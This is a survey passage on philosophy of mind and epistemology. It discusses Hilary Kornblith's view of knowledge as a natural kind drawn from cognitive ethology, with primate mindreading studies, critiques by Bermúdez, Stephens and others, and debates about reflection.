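Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suspects that the bonobos had learned when pointing helps them get food. In the familiarization trials, they had found that they would get the food without pointing, and the trials with a window looked much the same. With the solid barrier, a partner who got no help would find the food only a third of the time. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning in their data, but this check can't rule out habits that the bonobos had formed in years of dealing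 with people. Tauzin's explanation is also incomplete, though. The window was the only difference between the two kinds of test trial, so the bonobos must at least have noticed whether the barrier blocked their partner's view.

Tauzin prefers tasks that are new to the animals. He and his colleagues gave apes and human infants a task that required them to adjust how they pointed, without practice, to show where an object was. Both could adjust their pointing, but only the infants did so to help someone who was ignorant or mistaken. Townrow and Krupenye think the earlier negative results arose because the apes had no reason to expect a partner who was cooperative but uninformed.

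Three bonobos is also a very small sample. Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three communicated more with the ignorant partner. She had earlier found that wild chimpanzees give more warning calls about a snake when their companions haven't seen it. Bonobos at this facility also differ a good deal in how they point. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* reports an attempt to train five of them to point at people. Only Kanzi continued, partly because Nyota, who pointed at cups in the other study, never began pointing at people.

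### Representing knowledge before belief

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) argue in *Knowledge before belief* that representing what others know is a more basic ability than representing what they believe. On their reading of the evidence, nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and children understand knowledge before belief. Adults also judge what someone knows faster than what someone believes, and some patients who can no longer track beliefs may still track knowledge. If knowledge is a kind of true belief, one might instead expect a creature to need the notion of belief before it could think of anyone as knowing something.

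They think that what primates and young children attribute is knowledge because it has several distinctive features. It is factive, meaning that one can't represent someone as knowing something one takes to be false. It can come from any of the senses. One can attribute it without sharing it, as when a child realises that her brother knows what is in a box but she doesn't. It also requires more than a true belief.

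An experiment with monkeys by Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean supports the last point. *Actual Knowledge*, the reply by Phillips and colleagues to their commentators, describes it. A monkey watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two containers. A screen then blocked the person's view. In some trials the fruit moved out of its container and back in, and in others the container moved off the fruit and back over it. Either way, everything ended up where the person had last seen it, so the person's belief about the fruit was still true. The researchers measured how long the monkeys looked at what the person did next, since monkeys tend to look longer at unexpected events. The monkeys expected the person to reach for the fruit in the right place if the container had moved, but not if the fruit had moved.

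Phillips and colleagues think this is what we should expect if monkeys represent knowledge. After the fruit has left and come back, the person is right about where it is only by coincidence. A monkey that represented true beliefs should have expected the person to reach correctly in both conditions. But the monkeys needn't understand coincidence. They may just connect a person with an object the person has seen, and stop doing so if the object moves while the person can't see it.

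One objection from the commentaries is that apes do attribute beliefs. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, reports a 2016 study in which great apes passed a test designed for infants. The apes watched films in which a person saw an object being hidden but did not see it being removed. An eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked as the person came back to search. They tended to look first at the place where the person wrongly believed the object was. *Evolutionary foundations of knowledge and belief attribution in nonhuman primates* (2021) adds that macaques have also passed such a test, and proposes that the abilities to attribute knowledge and belief both evolved long ago.

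In 2019, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues made it less likely that a rule about behaviour explains these results. They let apes explore a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. For some apes it was opaque, while others could see through it from close up. The apes then watched a film of a person behind such a barrier while someone else moved an object. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier expected the person to search in the wrong place. All the apes saw the same film, so a rule about the person's visible behaviour can't explain the difference.

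*Knowledge before belief in non‐human primates* (2026) re-examines the primate evidence and finds it more consistent with primates attributing beliefs than with their not doing so, but grants that more research is needed. If that is right, Phillips and colleagues lose their evidence from primates but keep what they draw from children and adults. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief*, accepts that people attribute knowledge faster than belief, but he thinks *Knowledge before belief* doesn't explain why. *Actual Knowledge* explains the difference by arguing that tracking what someone knows requires only one's own picture of the world, with a record of which parts the other person shares, while tracking a belief that may be false requires a second picture.

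Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription*, agree that something like knowledge comes first but doubt that it is the adult notion of knowledge. Suppose Eve sees Clark Kent go into a house. An adult who thinks Eve hasn't heard that Clark Kent is Superman will deny that she knows Superman is in the house. Children start to make such distinctions at about four, when they also begin to understand false beliefs. Rakoczy and Proft infer that younger children, and perhaps other primates, keep track only of what others have witnessed. This would fit the monkeys' behaviour in Horschler's experiment and most of the competition results.

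These studies examine how minds keep track of knowledge, which they may do imperfectly. *Actual Knowledge* notes that ordinary people seem fairly willing to attribute knowledge in some cases that philosophers invented as examples of its absence. For Kornblith's purposes, a study of how macaques classify one another is rather like a study of what the public calls knowledge. He could learn from it that the state macaques track is useful to know about, and so perhaps real, but not what that state consists of. What the monkeys in Horschler's experiment had themselves learned about the fruit is more useful to him, whether it turns out to be knowledge or only true belief.

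## Does explaining animal behaviour require knowledge as well as belief?

A plover that sees a fox coming towards her eggs performs her broken-wing display. We can explain this by saying that she believes a fox is coming and wants it to go somewhere else. The explanation is just as good if she has mistaken a clump of brown grass moving in the wind for a fox, because a false belief affects an animal's behaviour in the same way as a true one.

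Kornblith accepts this. He thinks that beliefs and desires are enough to explain what one animal does on one occasion, so he uses knowledge to explain why plovers as a species have the capacity to detect foxes.

### Kornblith's argument

To live in its environment, a plover has to find food, recognise its own nest and tell a fox from a sheep, and it can't do these things without taking in information and storing some of it. Kornblith holds that many animals store such information as beliefs, because talk of beliefs captures what different animals have in common, which a description of their chemistry would miss.

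Kornblith then appeals to natural selection. *Challenging Exclusionary Naturalism* (Cockram 2014) traces this step to a 1985 passage in which Kornblith borrows Quine's remark that there is "some encouragement in Darwin." Creatures that are badly wrong about their surroundings tend to die before they reproduce. True beliefs generally help an animal feed itself and stay alive, so selection favours ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones.

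So far the argument covers only true belief. Kornblith moves to knowledge by asking what could explain the success of a whole species. A lucky guess might save one plover from one fox, but luck can't explain why plovers have gone on detecting foxes for thousands of generations. To explain that, he says, we have to mention a stable capacity, attuned to the environment, that reliably produces true beliefs. Kornblith takes reliably produced true belief to be what ethologists are talking about when they say that animals know things.

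Bermúdez (2006) points out in *Knowledge, Naturalism, and Cognitive Ethology* that this is an unusual sort of reliabilism. Most reliabilists ask what else a single true belief needs to be knowledge, but Kornblith begins with the animal's capacities. On his view, an animal has knowledge of some subject, such as where predators are, to the extent that it has capacities that reliably give it true beliefs about that subject.

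Stephens (2016), in *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind*, breaks Kornblith's theory into ten claims and treats as essential the claim that knowledge plays a causal and explanatory role in ethology. Kornblith's last step is to conclude that knowledge is a natural kind in Boyd's sense, a homeostatic property cluster, because it plays this role and so supports successful predictions. The cluster consists of reliably produced true beliefs that help produce behaviour that meets the animal's biological needs, and that therefore have a place in the Darwinian explanation of why certain traits survived.

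### Two invented birds

Some made-up numbers help to show what is doing the explaining here. Suppose two kinds of bird live on the same beach. Now and then something moves in the grass, and a bird has to judge whether it is a threat. A correct response gains the bird 10 units of whatever counts towards surviving and reproducing, and a wrong response loses it 4. Birds of the first kind judge correctly 90% of the time. Birds of the second kind judge correctly 50% of the time, so they might as well toss a coin. The average result per alarm is:

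- first kind: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6
- second kind: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.0

If the birds inherit their powers of detection and don't differ in other ways, the first kind will have more descendants. We couldn't have predicted this from what one bird believed on one occasion, since a bird of either kind might believe there is a fox in the grass and run. We needed to know how often such beliefs are true. So Kornblith is right that belief alone doesn't explain why the capacity spreads.

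But the calculation uses a rate of correct responses and two payoffs, with no reference to knowledge. A critic can say that truth and reliability fully explain the behaviour, and that the word "knowledge" adds nothing.

Kornblith has a good answer to a crude version of this objection. Suppose a chemist explains why salt dissolves in water by describing how H₂O molecules pull the salt's ions apart. She hasn't shown that water plays no part, because water is H₂O. If knowledge is reliably produced true belief, an explanation in terms of truth and reliability is likewise an explanation in terms of knowledge.

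The objection is harder to answer if truth and reliability explain different things. When one of the coin-tossing birds happens to be right, it gains 10 units, just as the better bird does, regardless of how it came by its belief. Truth explains why a bird does well on a particular occasion, while reliability explains why birds of its kind do well on average. Neither explanation seems to need a single state that is both true and reliably produced.

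The example also suggests that Kornblith's division is slightly wrong. He uses belief to explain what individuals do and knowledge to explain facts about the species, but explaining even one bird's success takes more than belief. To explain why a plover's eggs survived this morning, and not just why she fluttered, we have to mention that she was right about the fox. To explain how she has survived many alarms, we have to mention that she is usually right.

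The combination of truth and reliability supports predictions that truth alone does not. Suppose two jays each dig up an acorn, one remembering where it buried it and the other guessing. If we learn only that both had true beliefs, we can predict that each will get this acorn. If we learn that the first jay knew where its acorn was, we can also predict that it will find most of its others. By saying that the jay knew, we convey in one word that it is right this time and is likely to be right next time. This makes knowledge a convenient category, but it doesn't show that knowledge has the sort of underlying unity that gold has.

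Olsson (2021) suggests in *Explicationist Epistemology and the Explanatory Role of Knowledge* that convenience of this sort may be enough. He restates Kornblith's theory using the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is useful for some purpose. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday word "fish", which once covered whales, with a narrower term for cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills all their lives. These animals have more in common, so zoologists can state more general truths about them. Carnap called a concept fruitful if it figures in many such generalisations. Olsson thinks that when Kornblith calls knowledge an important phenomenon in the animal world, he is saying little more than that the concept of reliably acquired true belief is fruitful in ethology.

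On Olsson's version, the redundancy objection depends on whether ethologists capture more general truths with one term for reliably acquired true belief than with separate terms for its parts. Ethologists often write that animals "know" things, but that doesn't settle the question, because in many of those sentences they could have written "can detect" or "correctly believes" instead.

### Does selection favour true beliefs?

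In 2009 the philosopher Tuomas Pernu raised two difficulties for treating knowledge as something that scientists can study. If "knowledge" refers to the mental states that cause an animal's behaviour, it is hard to see how truth can matter. Truth is a relation between a belief and the world, and the animal acts in the same way whether or not the belief is true. Kornblith avoids this difficulty by explaining successful behaviour instead of behaviour in general. But Pernu argued that a different problem arises if "knowledge" refers to the states that cause evolutionarily successful behaviour, because natural selection doesn't necessarily favour truth.

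The example of the two invented birds obscures this problem because it treats all mistakes as equally harmful, while some real mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that a small bird hears a hundred rustles, and that a hawk makes five of them. Hiding when there is no hawk does the bird 1 unit of harm, through lost feeding time, and failing to hide from a hawk does it 100. A nervous bird that takes every rustle for a hawk is wrong 95 times and suffers 95 units of harm. A calmer bird that judges 98 of the rustles correctly, but takes two of the hawks for wind, suffers 200, more than twice as much.

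One can defend Kornblith by describing the nervous bird differently. Perhaps it believes only that there could be a hawk, which is true every time, and hides because the risk isn't worth taking. This might be right, but we would need separate evidence about which belief the bird has. If we always ascribe whichever belief is true, animals will count as reliable however they behave.

A better defence is that the argument works well for some subjects and less well for others. A bird can err on the safe side about hawks, but if it is wrong about where its nest is, it won't find its eggs. Selection should therefore favour true beliefs about places more consistently than true beliefs about threats. Even with threats, selection still favours accuracy if it doesn't require too much brain tissue or delay, because a bird that could tell every hawk from the wind would lose nothing through mistakes.

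Pernu thought that a naturalist could also keep knowledge and drop the requirement that it be true. This is consistent, but Kornblith would no longer be talking about what most philosophers recognise as knowledge. On the 95 occasions when there was no hawk, the nervous bird might still count as knowing that there was one.

### What holds the cluster together?

Even if ethologists need the category of knowledge in their explanations, further argument is needed to show that knowledge is a natural kind. Joachim Horvath criticised this inference in 2016, and the category of predator illustrates why it needs support. Ecologists can hardly do without that category, which they use to explain why hares are wary and why their numbers rise and fall as they do. But spiders, sharks and foxes share no inner structure that makes them predators. They belong together because of what they do to other animals.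 Knowledge may be a category of this sort, since a dolphin finding a fish by sonar and a plover finding her nest by sight use very different equipment.

That possibility matters to Kornblith's dispute with conceptual analysis. Cockram argues that calling knowledge a property cluster doesn't by itself rule out armchair methods. If a state is knowledge because of the role it plays, philosophers might learn something about that role by analysing how we describe it. Cockram thinks Kornblith rules out such methods only by adding the causal theory of reference and the claim that natural kinds have essential properties for scientists to discover.

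Even Boyd's account requires something to keep the properties together, as common ancestry and interbreeding do for wolves. Nobody could have learned from the meaning of "skull" that a certain kind of skull goes with hunting in packs. Truth and reliability, however, go together partly by definition. A reliable process is one that tends to produce true beliefs, so we learn nothing about the world from the fact that most reliably produced beliefs are true.

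The other links in Kornblith's cluster are causal. True beliefs lead to successful behaviour, successful animals have more young, and the young inherit the capacity that produced the beliefs. This process can also restore some lost accuracy. Suppose a new predator arrives on the beach, and the better of the two invented birds, unfamiliar with it, now judges correctly only 60% of the time. Its average falls from 8.6 to 4.4. Any bird that happens to be better at spotting the predator will leave more descendants, so the rate of correct judgements may climb again over many generations, provided that the birds vary in the right way and don't die out first. This is the kind of support in the face of outside change that Boyd had in mind.

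Perception and learning also keep an animal's beliefs roughly in line with its surroundings from minute to minute. If a plover believes that an intruder is following her and he stops, her belief becomes false, but the birds in Ristau's experiments kept looking back, so the error wouldn't last long. These processes arguably hold Kornblith's cluster together more directly than selection does.

It is still unclear whether animal knowledge is one natural kind or many. According to de Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the bodily process behind a disease is a mechanism that makes its symptoms, its response to treatment and its usual course occur together. In type 1 diabetes, for example, a lack of insulin explains both the thirst and the fact that injections of insulin help. The plover's eyes and memory might be the corresponding mechanism for what she knows about her nest.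 But bats have a different mechanism and bloodhounds have another, so by this standard sight, sonar and smell look like better candidates for natural kinds than knowledge does. Natural selection shaped all of these mechanisms, but that doesn't make them one kind, since it also shaped livers and wings.

Kornblith could respond by adopting a weaker standard for natural kinds than Boyd's, which some philosophers of science think is too demanding. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a kind to serve scientists' purposes, and that what matters is how stable the cluster of properties is. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) object that Boyd's account excludes many categories scientists use and includes some they don't recognise. If stability is enough, knowledge has a fair claim to be a natural kind, since animals that rely on intelligence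 to survive have had mostly true beliefs about food and shelter for a very long time. But predators have an equally good claim. The weaker the standard, the less Kornblith can infer from knowledge meeting it, and the less reason there is to expect knowledge to have a hidden nature that armchair philosophers were bound to miss.

### Could neuroscience drop knowledge altogether?

Bermúdez is puzzled that Kornblith appeals to ethology at all. Ethologists openly apply the everyday psychology of belief and desire to animals, so Bermúdez asks why Kornblith doesn't argue directly from the place of that psychology in the science of the human mind. He suggests that Kornblith thinks psychologists explain what individuals do, for which belief is enough, while ethologists explain the capacities of species.

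Bermúdez thinks this gets psychology wrong. Cognitive psychologists study capacities, such as recognising faces, and have little interest in why somebody did something on a particular occasion. They explain each capacity by breaking it down into simpler operations, and these explanations make very little use of the everyday notions of belief and knowledge. If he is right, scientists can explain a cognitive capacity without mentioning knowledge.

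This objection conflates the question of how a capacity works with the question of why animals have it. A psychologist who describes how a plover's brain picks out the outline of a fox has explained how the plover detects foxes. To explain why plovers have a brain that does this, she would also have to say that it identifies foxes correctly often enough to give plovers a net benefit. Kornblith can therefore agree with Bermúdez about psychology and still maintain that the second question belongs to ethology. But the answer to that question mentions only how accurately the brain identifies foxes, so it leads back to the redundancy objection.

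Bermúdez also denies that ethology is a science of information processing. Kornblith had written that seeing an animal's cognitive equipment as picking up and processing information "commits one to the notion of animal knowledge." Bermúdez answers with Ristau's own definition of her field as the study of animals' mental experiences, which include pleasure, pain, wanting and believing. These belong to the whole animal, whereas information processing goes on in its parts. A cell in a plover's eye can respond to an edge although neither the cell nor the plover believes anything about edges. Bermúdez concludes that Kornblith may be quite wrong to equate information processing with knowledge, at least in any sense of "knowledge" that would interest an epistemologist.

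He is right about the sentence he quotes, but Kornblith's argument doesn't depend on it. The second chapter of Kornblith's book has separate sections on the step from information to belief and the step from belief to knowledge. The evidence for the first step is how flexibly animals such as plovers behave, and it concerns the whole bird, as Ristau's definition requires.

Bermúdez's most radical suggestion is that scientists may one day stop talking about knowledge. This view is called eliminativism, and its best-known defender, Paul Churchland, holds that a mature science of the brain will discard our everyday notions of belief and knowledge, as science has discarded other theories. If eliminativism is true, cognitive ethology is no more a science than everyday psychology is, and ethologists' talk of knowledge is no evidence that knowledge exists. Bermúdez also mentions a milder possibility,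 which he illustrates from William Lycan, that words like "belief" may refer imprecisely to a real kind that will look quite different once psychologists understand it. He asks what reason Kornblith has, apart from the way ethologists talk, to expect science to keep the concept of knowledge.

Kornblith replied that ethology's success is reason enough to think that "belief" and "knowledge" refer to something. We should believe in whatever our successful sciences are committed to, he argues, and ethologists have used belief and knowledge to explain patterns of behaviour that nobody can explain in any other way. He grants that neuroscientists could in principle undermine some or even all of these explanations. But explanations at different levels don't have to compete, and he sees no more reason to expect neuroscience to undermine ethology than to expect physics to undermine biology.

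Kornblith's reply to eliminativism is reasonable. Nobody has a neural account of what plovers do around intruders, and if someone produced one, it would more likely show how the birds store beliefs about foxes than that they have none. But Kornblith discusses belief and knowledge together, and his explanations might succeed because of belief alone. A critic who accepts that plovers have beliefs, many of them true, can agree with everything he says against Churchland and still think the word "knowledge" is unnecessary.

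### Which science decides?

Kornblith claims that the account of knowledge he draws from ethology is the only viable one. Stephens's main criticism is to ask why ethologists should settle what knowledge is, given that present-day neuroscientists use the word "knowledge" constantly, even if Churchland's neuroscientists of the future may have no use for it.

Martin Kusch had raised the question in 2005 on behalf of sociologists of scientific knowledge, who study science as a social activity and treat knowledge as a product of communities. Kusch saw no reason to prefer the ethologists' account to theirs. Kornblith defended his preference, but Stephens thinks the defence misses the larger problem, because the sociologists aren't the only alternative. Cognitive neuroscientists are much closer to Kornblith's outlook, since they too study a natural phenomenon inside animals, but their account of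 knowledge differs from his.

Neuroscientists divide long-term memory into several systems. Procedural memory holds skills, such as riding a bicycle, and works without our awareness. Episodic memory holds events from one's own life, such as a visit to Paris. Semantic memory holds general information, such as that Paris is the capital of France, usually with no trace of when one learned it. Textbooks and review articles that Stephens quotes describe semantic memory as knowledge about the world, and some use the two terms interchangeably. They also use the category in explanations. For example, some patients with amnesia who have largely lost episodic memory can still acquire semantic knowledge, though slowly and with great effort. Researchers infer that the episodic system normally helps people acquire such knowledge but isn't necessary for it.

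Stephens concludes that for a neuroscientist knowledge is long-term memory, which needn't be true or reliable. One review he quotes lists opinions and beliefs among the contents of semantic memory. He also cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people make consistent errors in some kinds of reasoning. He admits that one could play down the conflict by saying that these errors show up mostly in contrived situations, and that animals' memories are usually true enough for practical purposes.

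Stephens recommends pluralism. Ethologists ask why animals behave as they do and how the behaviour benefits them, neuroscientists ask how the animals produce it, and each science gives a partial picture. On this view, reliably produced true belief is one viable account of knowledge, and long-term memory may be the structure underlying it. Stephens finds some support in Kornblith's own work. In 1993 Kornblith wrote that Boyd's account suggests "a rich overlapping structure of kinds in nature", with different sciences picking out related families of kinds. Kornblith also warned philosophers against deciding which sciences to take seriously, so it would be hard for him to rule out neuroscience.

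The two sciences may not have the same subject, though. "Knowledge" might be like "jade", which names two different minerals. Suppose a woman learned from a bad teacher that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She presumably stores this in semantic memory in the same way as the fact about Paris, and the same brain damage could destroy both memories. The neuroscientist's explanation works equally well for the true belief and the false one. By Kornblith's initial reasoning, it is therefore an explanation in terms of belief. If so, neuroscientists who speak of "semantic knowledge" are using the term loosely for stored information, and they don't disagree with Kornblith about knowledge.

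But Kornblith can't easily make this objection, because a neuroscientist could make the same one against him. Ethologists seldom define "knows" either. Kornblith read a requirement of reliability into their work because he thought their explanations needed it, but the example of the two invented birds leaves room for doubt about that.

Kusch and McKenna (2025), in *Kornblith, Naturalism, Relativism*, go further than Stephens. They argue that Kornblith's own commitments should leave him open to a "promiscuous pluralism" about knowledge, including kinds of knowledge he would dislike. Some would be non-factive, so that a person could know something false. Others would be relativistic, so that whether someone knows something would depend on a particular community's standards. A historian who writes about what medieval astronomers knew may well be using "know" in one or both of these ways. Kusch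 and McKenna doubt that Kornblith can keep his reliabilism, and think he may have to accept more relativism than he seems willing to.

How far he has to go depends on what he requires of a science before he accepts its categories. If any established field that uses the word "knowledge" counts, he can't exclude the sociologists. If a field has to produce explanations that nobody can match without the category, as he says ethologists do, he can demand that sociologists show why "what the community accepts" wouldn't serve them just as well. But "true belief from a reliable capacity" might also serve ethologists just as well, and he would have to explain why that phrase deserves the name "knowledge" more than the sociologists' phrase does. He can't say that the ethologists' phrase is closer to what we ordinarily mean by "knowledge" without giving the ordinary concept more authority than he wants.

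Kornblith's claim to have the only viable account was a response to other philosophers. It comes at the end of a chapter on human reflection, after he argues against those who think that a knower has to be able to reflect on her beliefs or give other people reasons for them. In his 2006 reply, he describes his procedure in the same way. He first drew a concept of knowledge from the ethologists, then looked for a serious rival in the philosophical literature, but not in neuroscience.

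## Does an account based on animals leave out what is distinctive of human knowledge?

People know things that no plover could know, such as that there is no largest prime number. They can also explain how they know, ask one another for information, and criticise one another for believing things on poor evidence. So even if animal knowledge is reliably produced true belief, human knowledge might be something else. *A Naturalistic Account of Intuitions* points out this gap in Kornblith's argument, since explaining what plovers and dolphins do doesn't by itself show that all knowledge is of one kind.

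Kornblith thinks people have the same kind of knowledge as animals but have extra ways of getting it. He grants that the idea of two kinds of knowledge is plausible at first sight, but he compares the human ability to reflect to an extra sense organ. Two creatures with different sense organs form beliefs in different ways, and nobody would conclude from this alone that they have different kinds of knowledge.

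### Logic and language

Kornblith describes human thought as having two layers. The lower layer, which we share with other animals, gathers information, and the upper layer lets us think about the resulting beliefs. Bermúdez points out that this picture depends on what he calls the subtraction assumption, which is that if we take away people's ability to think about their own beliefs, what is left is the kind of knowledge ethologists find in animals. He thinks the phrase "animal knowledge" makes this assumption look safer than it is. The phrase can mean either the knowledge that actual animals have or any knowledge that doesn't involve reflection, and these may differ.

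Bermúdez accepts that animals correct their beliefs. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever brings food, and an experimenter then starts delivering the food at random. The rat's belief now conflicts with what it sees, so it gives the belief up. It can do this without considering whether its evidence was good. But Bermúdez thinks that people, even when they aren't reflecting, draw inferences that a rat can't.

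Bermúdez argues in two steps. First, a creature can think about a thought only by thinking about a sentence that expresses it, so only language users can do it. Second, logical thinking requires the ability to think about thoughts. His example is any thought of the form "A or B", such as that the keys are in the car or on the table. He admits that this thought is about keys and not about other thoughts. But he holds that nobody can have it without being able to think about how the truth of one thought bears on the truth of another, since "A or B" rules out both being false.

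Bermúdez gives a second example, the step from "Fred is asleep" to "someone is asleep". To see why the step works, a thinker has to separate the name "Fred" from the property of being asleep and see that another name could take its place. Bermúdez thinks this also requires holding the thought in mind and examining its structure. If he is right, a woman who concludes that her keys must be in the car, because they aren't on the table, has reasoned in a way that no rat could, even if she never reflects on it.

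Kornblith rejects the second step. Young children use the word "or" and reason by elimination long before they have any concept of a thought being true or false. They are sensitive to the logical structure of their thoughts without having thoughts about that structure, much as they speak grammatically without knowing what a verb is. Kornblith thinks animals are sensitive to logical structure in the same way. Medieval philosophers called reasoning by elimination "the syllogism of the dog" because they believed that a dog chasing an animal to a fork in the path would sniff one branch and, if it found no scent, run down the other without sniffing.

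The point about children is a good one, but the story about the dog is weak evidence. Even if dogs behave like this, a dog might expect its quarry on either path and drop one expectation when it finds no scent there, which wouldn't require a thought containing "or". Bermúdez says he has elsewhere described forms of animal reasoning that don't require logical concepts. Kornblith has removed one reason for thinking that animals can't reason logically, but he hasn't shown that they can.

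Kornblith may not need to. If a woman finds her keys by logic and a dog finds a rabbit by some simpler process, both may still have reached true beliefs reliably. He already counts sight and sonar as two ways of getting the same thing, and he can add logic to the list. Bermúdez says the trouble appears when we consider how beliefs support one another, rather than each belief alone. But he doesn't explain why beliefs with better logical connections would be a different kind of knowledge.

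Human reasoning raises another difficulty for Kornblith, who explains reliable capacities by natural selection. Knowing that there is no largest prime didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. Kornblith could say that selection favoured a general ability to reason, which people now also use in mathematics. But this wouldn't explain why mathematicians are so reliable about prime numbers in particular. Much of that reliability must come from learning from other mathematicians and checking one another's proofs.

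### Does a knower have to reflect?

The philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. A person has animal knowledge when her belief is a direct response to her surroundings, her past or her own experience, "with little or no benefit of reflection or understanding." She has reflective knowledge when she also understands how the belief fits with the rest of what she believes, including how she came to hold it. For example, a driver who glances at an accurate fuel gauge has animal knowledge that the tank is half full. If she also understands how she learned this and why the gauge is a good guide, she has reflective knowledge.

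Kornblith doesn't deny that one can draw this distinction, but he asks why the driver's extra understanding gives her a different kind of knowledge instead of just more knowledge. Smithies explains this complaint in *Reflection On* by pointing out that one could also distinguish knowledge acquired on weekdays from knowledge acquired at weekends.

Laurence BonJour gives reflection a larger role than Sosa does. He thinks a belief isn't knowledge at all unless the believer has access to good reasons for it. Norman, the reliable clairvoyant, believes that the president is in New York but has no evidence for it. BonJour considers this irresponsible, because he thinks part of our duty as believers is to reflect critically on what we believe.

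In his 2012 book *On Reflection*, Kornblith objects that people form most of their beliefs without reflecting on them, so on BonJour's view they would know very little. He also argues that requiring reflection leads to a regress. When someone reflects on a belief, she forms further beliefs about her reasons for it. If those beliefs have to be justified too, she must reflect on them as well, and she will never finish.

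One might reply that a knower needs only to be able to find good reasons if she looks for them. Kornblith therefore also asks what happens when people do look. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked people which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Instead, people mentioned nonexistent differences in things like texture.

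Kornblith says that market researchers have found something similar with laundry detergent. People who used the same detergent from packages of different colours reported that some packages gave far better results than others. He argues that in such cases, people who reflect keep their mistaken beliefs and become more confident in them.

BonJour answered that careful reflection would expose these mistakes. The subjects would notice that they had formed their opinion first and thought of reasons afterwards, and their reasons wouldn't survive scrutiny, because the products were identical. Kornblith replied that a person can't discover by reflection that two products are identical. A subject's reasons seem to her the same as those she would give if one product really were better, so nothing prompts her to keep reflecting. BonJour's theory implies that her belief is justified until she finds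 her mistake.

This is a strong reply to BonJour, but the experiments mainly show that people are bad at reporting what caused their beliefs. Reflection can also mean checking whether a belief is correct. Someone who adds up a column of figures again can find an error without learning why she made it. Smithies argues that even the people choosing stockings could have realised, by reflecting well, that they had no reason to think the pairs differed.

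He also cites experiments in which reflection helped. One used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. People did better when they had to give a reason for each move. In another, asking people to deliberate about charitable giving counteracted their tendency to favour a single identified victim over victims they knew only as statistics. Kornblith can accept results like these, since he thinks reflection is valuable exactly to the extent that it makes people more reliable. The evidence suggests that how much it does so varies with the task.

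Smithies connects justification to reflection without requiring anyone to reflect. He holds that a belief is justified if it would survive reflection by an ideal version of the believer, who has the same evidence but unlimited and faultless powers of reflection. Animals can then have justified beliefs, and there is no regress. But Norman's belief isn't justified, because an ideal Norman would realise that he had no evidence that he had any way of knowing where the president is. Smithies admits that he is partly explaining justification in terms of itself, since faultless reflection is reflection that is justified.

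His view has an odd consequence for some animals. Many migrating birds can detect the earth's magnetic field. If this sense gives a robin something like an experience of south, the robin's belief about which way is south might survive ideal reflection. But if the sense produces only the belief, the robin is in the same position as Norman and doesn't know which way to fly. Kornblith could say that the robin knows in either case, because it reliably gets the direction right. An ethologist could explain the robin's success without finding out whether it has such an experience, which seems to support Kornblith's view. Someone who shares BonJour's intuition about Norman could answer that ethologists aren't asking about justification.

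Smithies also thinks reflection matters for a reason unrelated to reliability. We hold people, but not animals, responsible for what they believe and do. Kornblith himself says that if his neighbour's dog gets loose and ruins his flowers, the neighbour is to blame. According to Smithies, the dog isn't responsible because it can't understand the standards we would be holding it to, or use that understanding to control its behaviour, which would require reflection. He concludes that Sosa was right to distinguish two kinds of knowledge, because people can be responsible for what they know in a way that dogs can't.

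This explains why reflection is important, but the conclusion about knowledge doesn't follow. We may blame an adult but not a toddler for breaking a vase, yet there aren't two kinds of breaking. Kornblith could likewise agree that people are responsible for their beliefs and still hold that people and dogs have the same kind of knowledge.

### Reflection as a social activity

If reflection does so little for the people who engage in it, the success of science is puzzling, because scientists reflect a great deal and have produced some of the best examples of knowledge. According to Bishop (2024), in *Hilary Kornblith’s Scientific Epistemology*, Kornblith addresses this puzzle in his later book. Drawing on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, Kornblith argues that reflection makes groups, but not individuals, better at getting knowledge.

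Suppose a chemist believes her own hypothesis mainly because she was the one who thought of it. If she asks herself why she believes it, she will probably come up with more flattering reasons. But to persuade her colleagues, she has to give them reasons they can check, and a rival will be much keener than she is to find a mistake. Their scrutiny can correct errors even if her reasons are a poor account of how she arrived at her belief.

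Kornblith doesn't claim that this always works, since some groups make their members more confident and less accurate. Bishop finds the story compelling but suspects that Kornblith is too pessimistic about individuals. If a group's effect depends on the circumstances, the effect of reflecting alone may too. The Tower of Hanoi experiment suggests that Bishop is right, at least about some problems.

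Kornblith can hold that knowledge doesn't consist in taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, even if people couldn't get some of their knowledge without it. In the same way, people need telescopes to know about distant galaxies, but a telescope isn't part of what knowledge is. The role he gives to groups therefore needn't conflict with his earlier denial that a knower has to take part in this practice.

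This also helps explain why mathematicians are reliable about prime numbers. Their training and their habit of checking proofs keep their beliefs accurate where natural selection can't. But Kornblith would then have to explain the reliability of human knowledge partly by social practices, whereas his account of animals relies on selection and perception. He would need to study groups of people as well as animal behaviour.

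### Knowledge as a label for good informants

The British philosopher Edward Craig gave social life a more basic role in his 1990 book *Knowledge and the State of Nature*. He asked why people have a concept of knowledge at all, rather than what knowledge is, and proposed that they need the concept to identify good informants.

*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) sets out Craig's argument. Craig imagines a small, cooperative community whose members depend on one another for information. A member who wants to know whether a tiger is coming needs to find someone who is likely enough to be right for her purposes and who will tell her honestly. She must also be able to reach him now, understand him, believe him and recognise him as a good informant, for example by seeing that he is at the top of a tree. Craig calls such a person a "protoknower".

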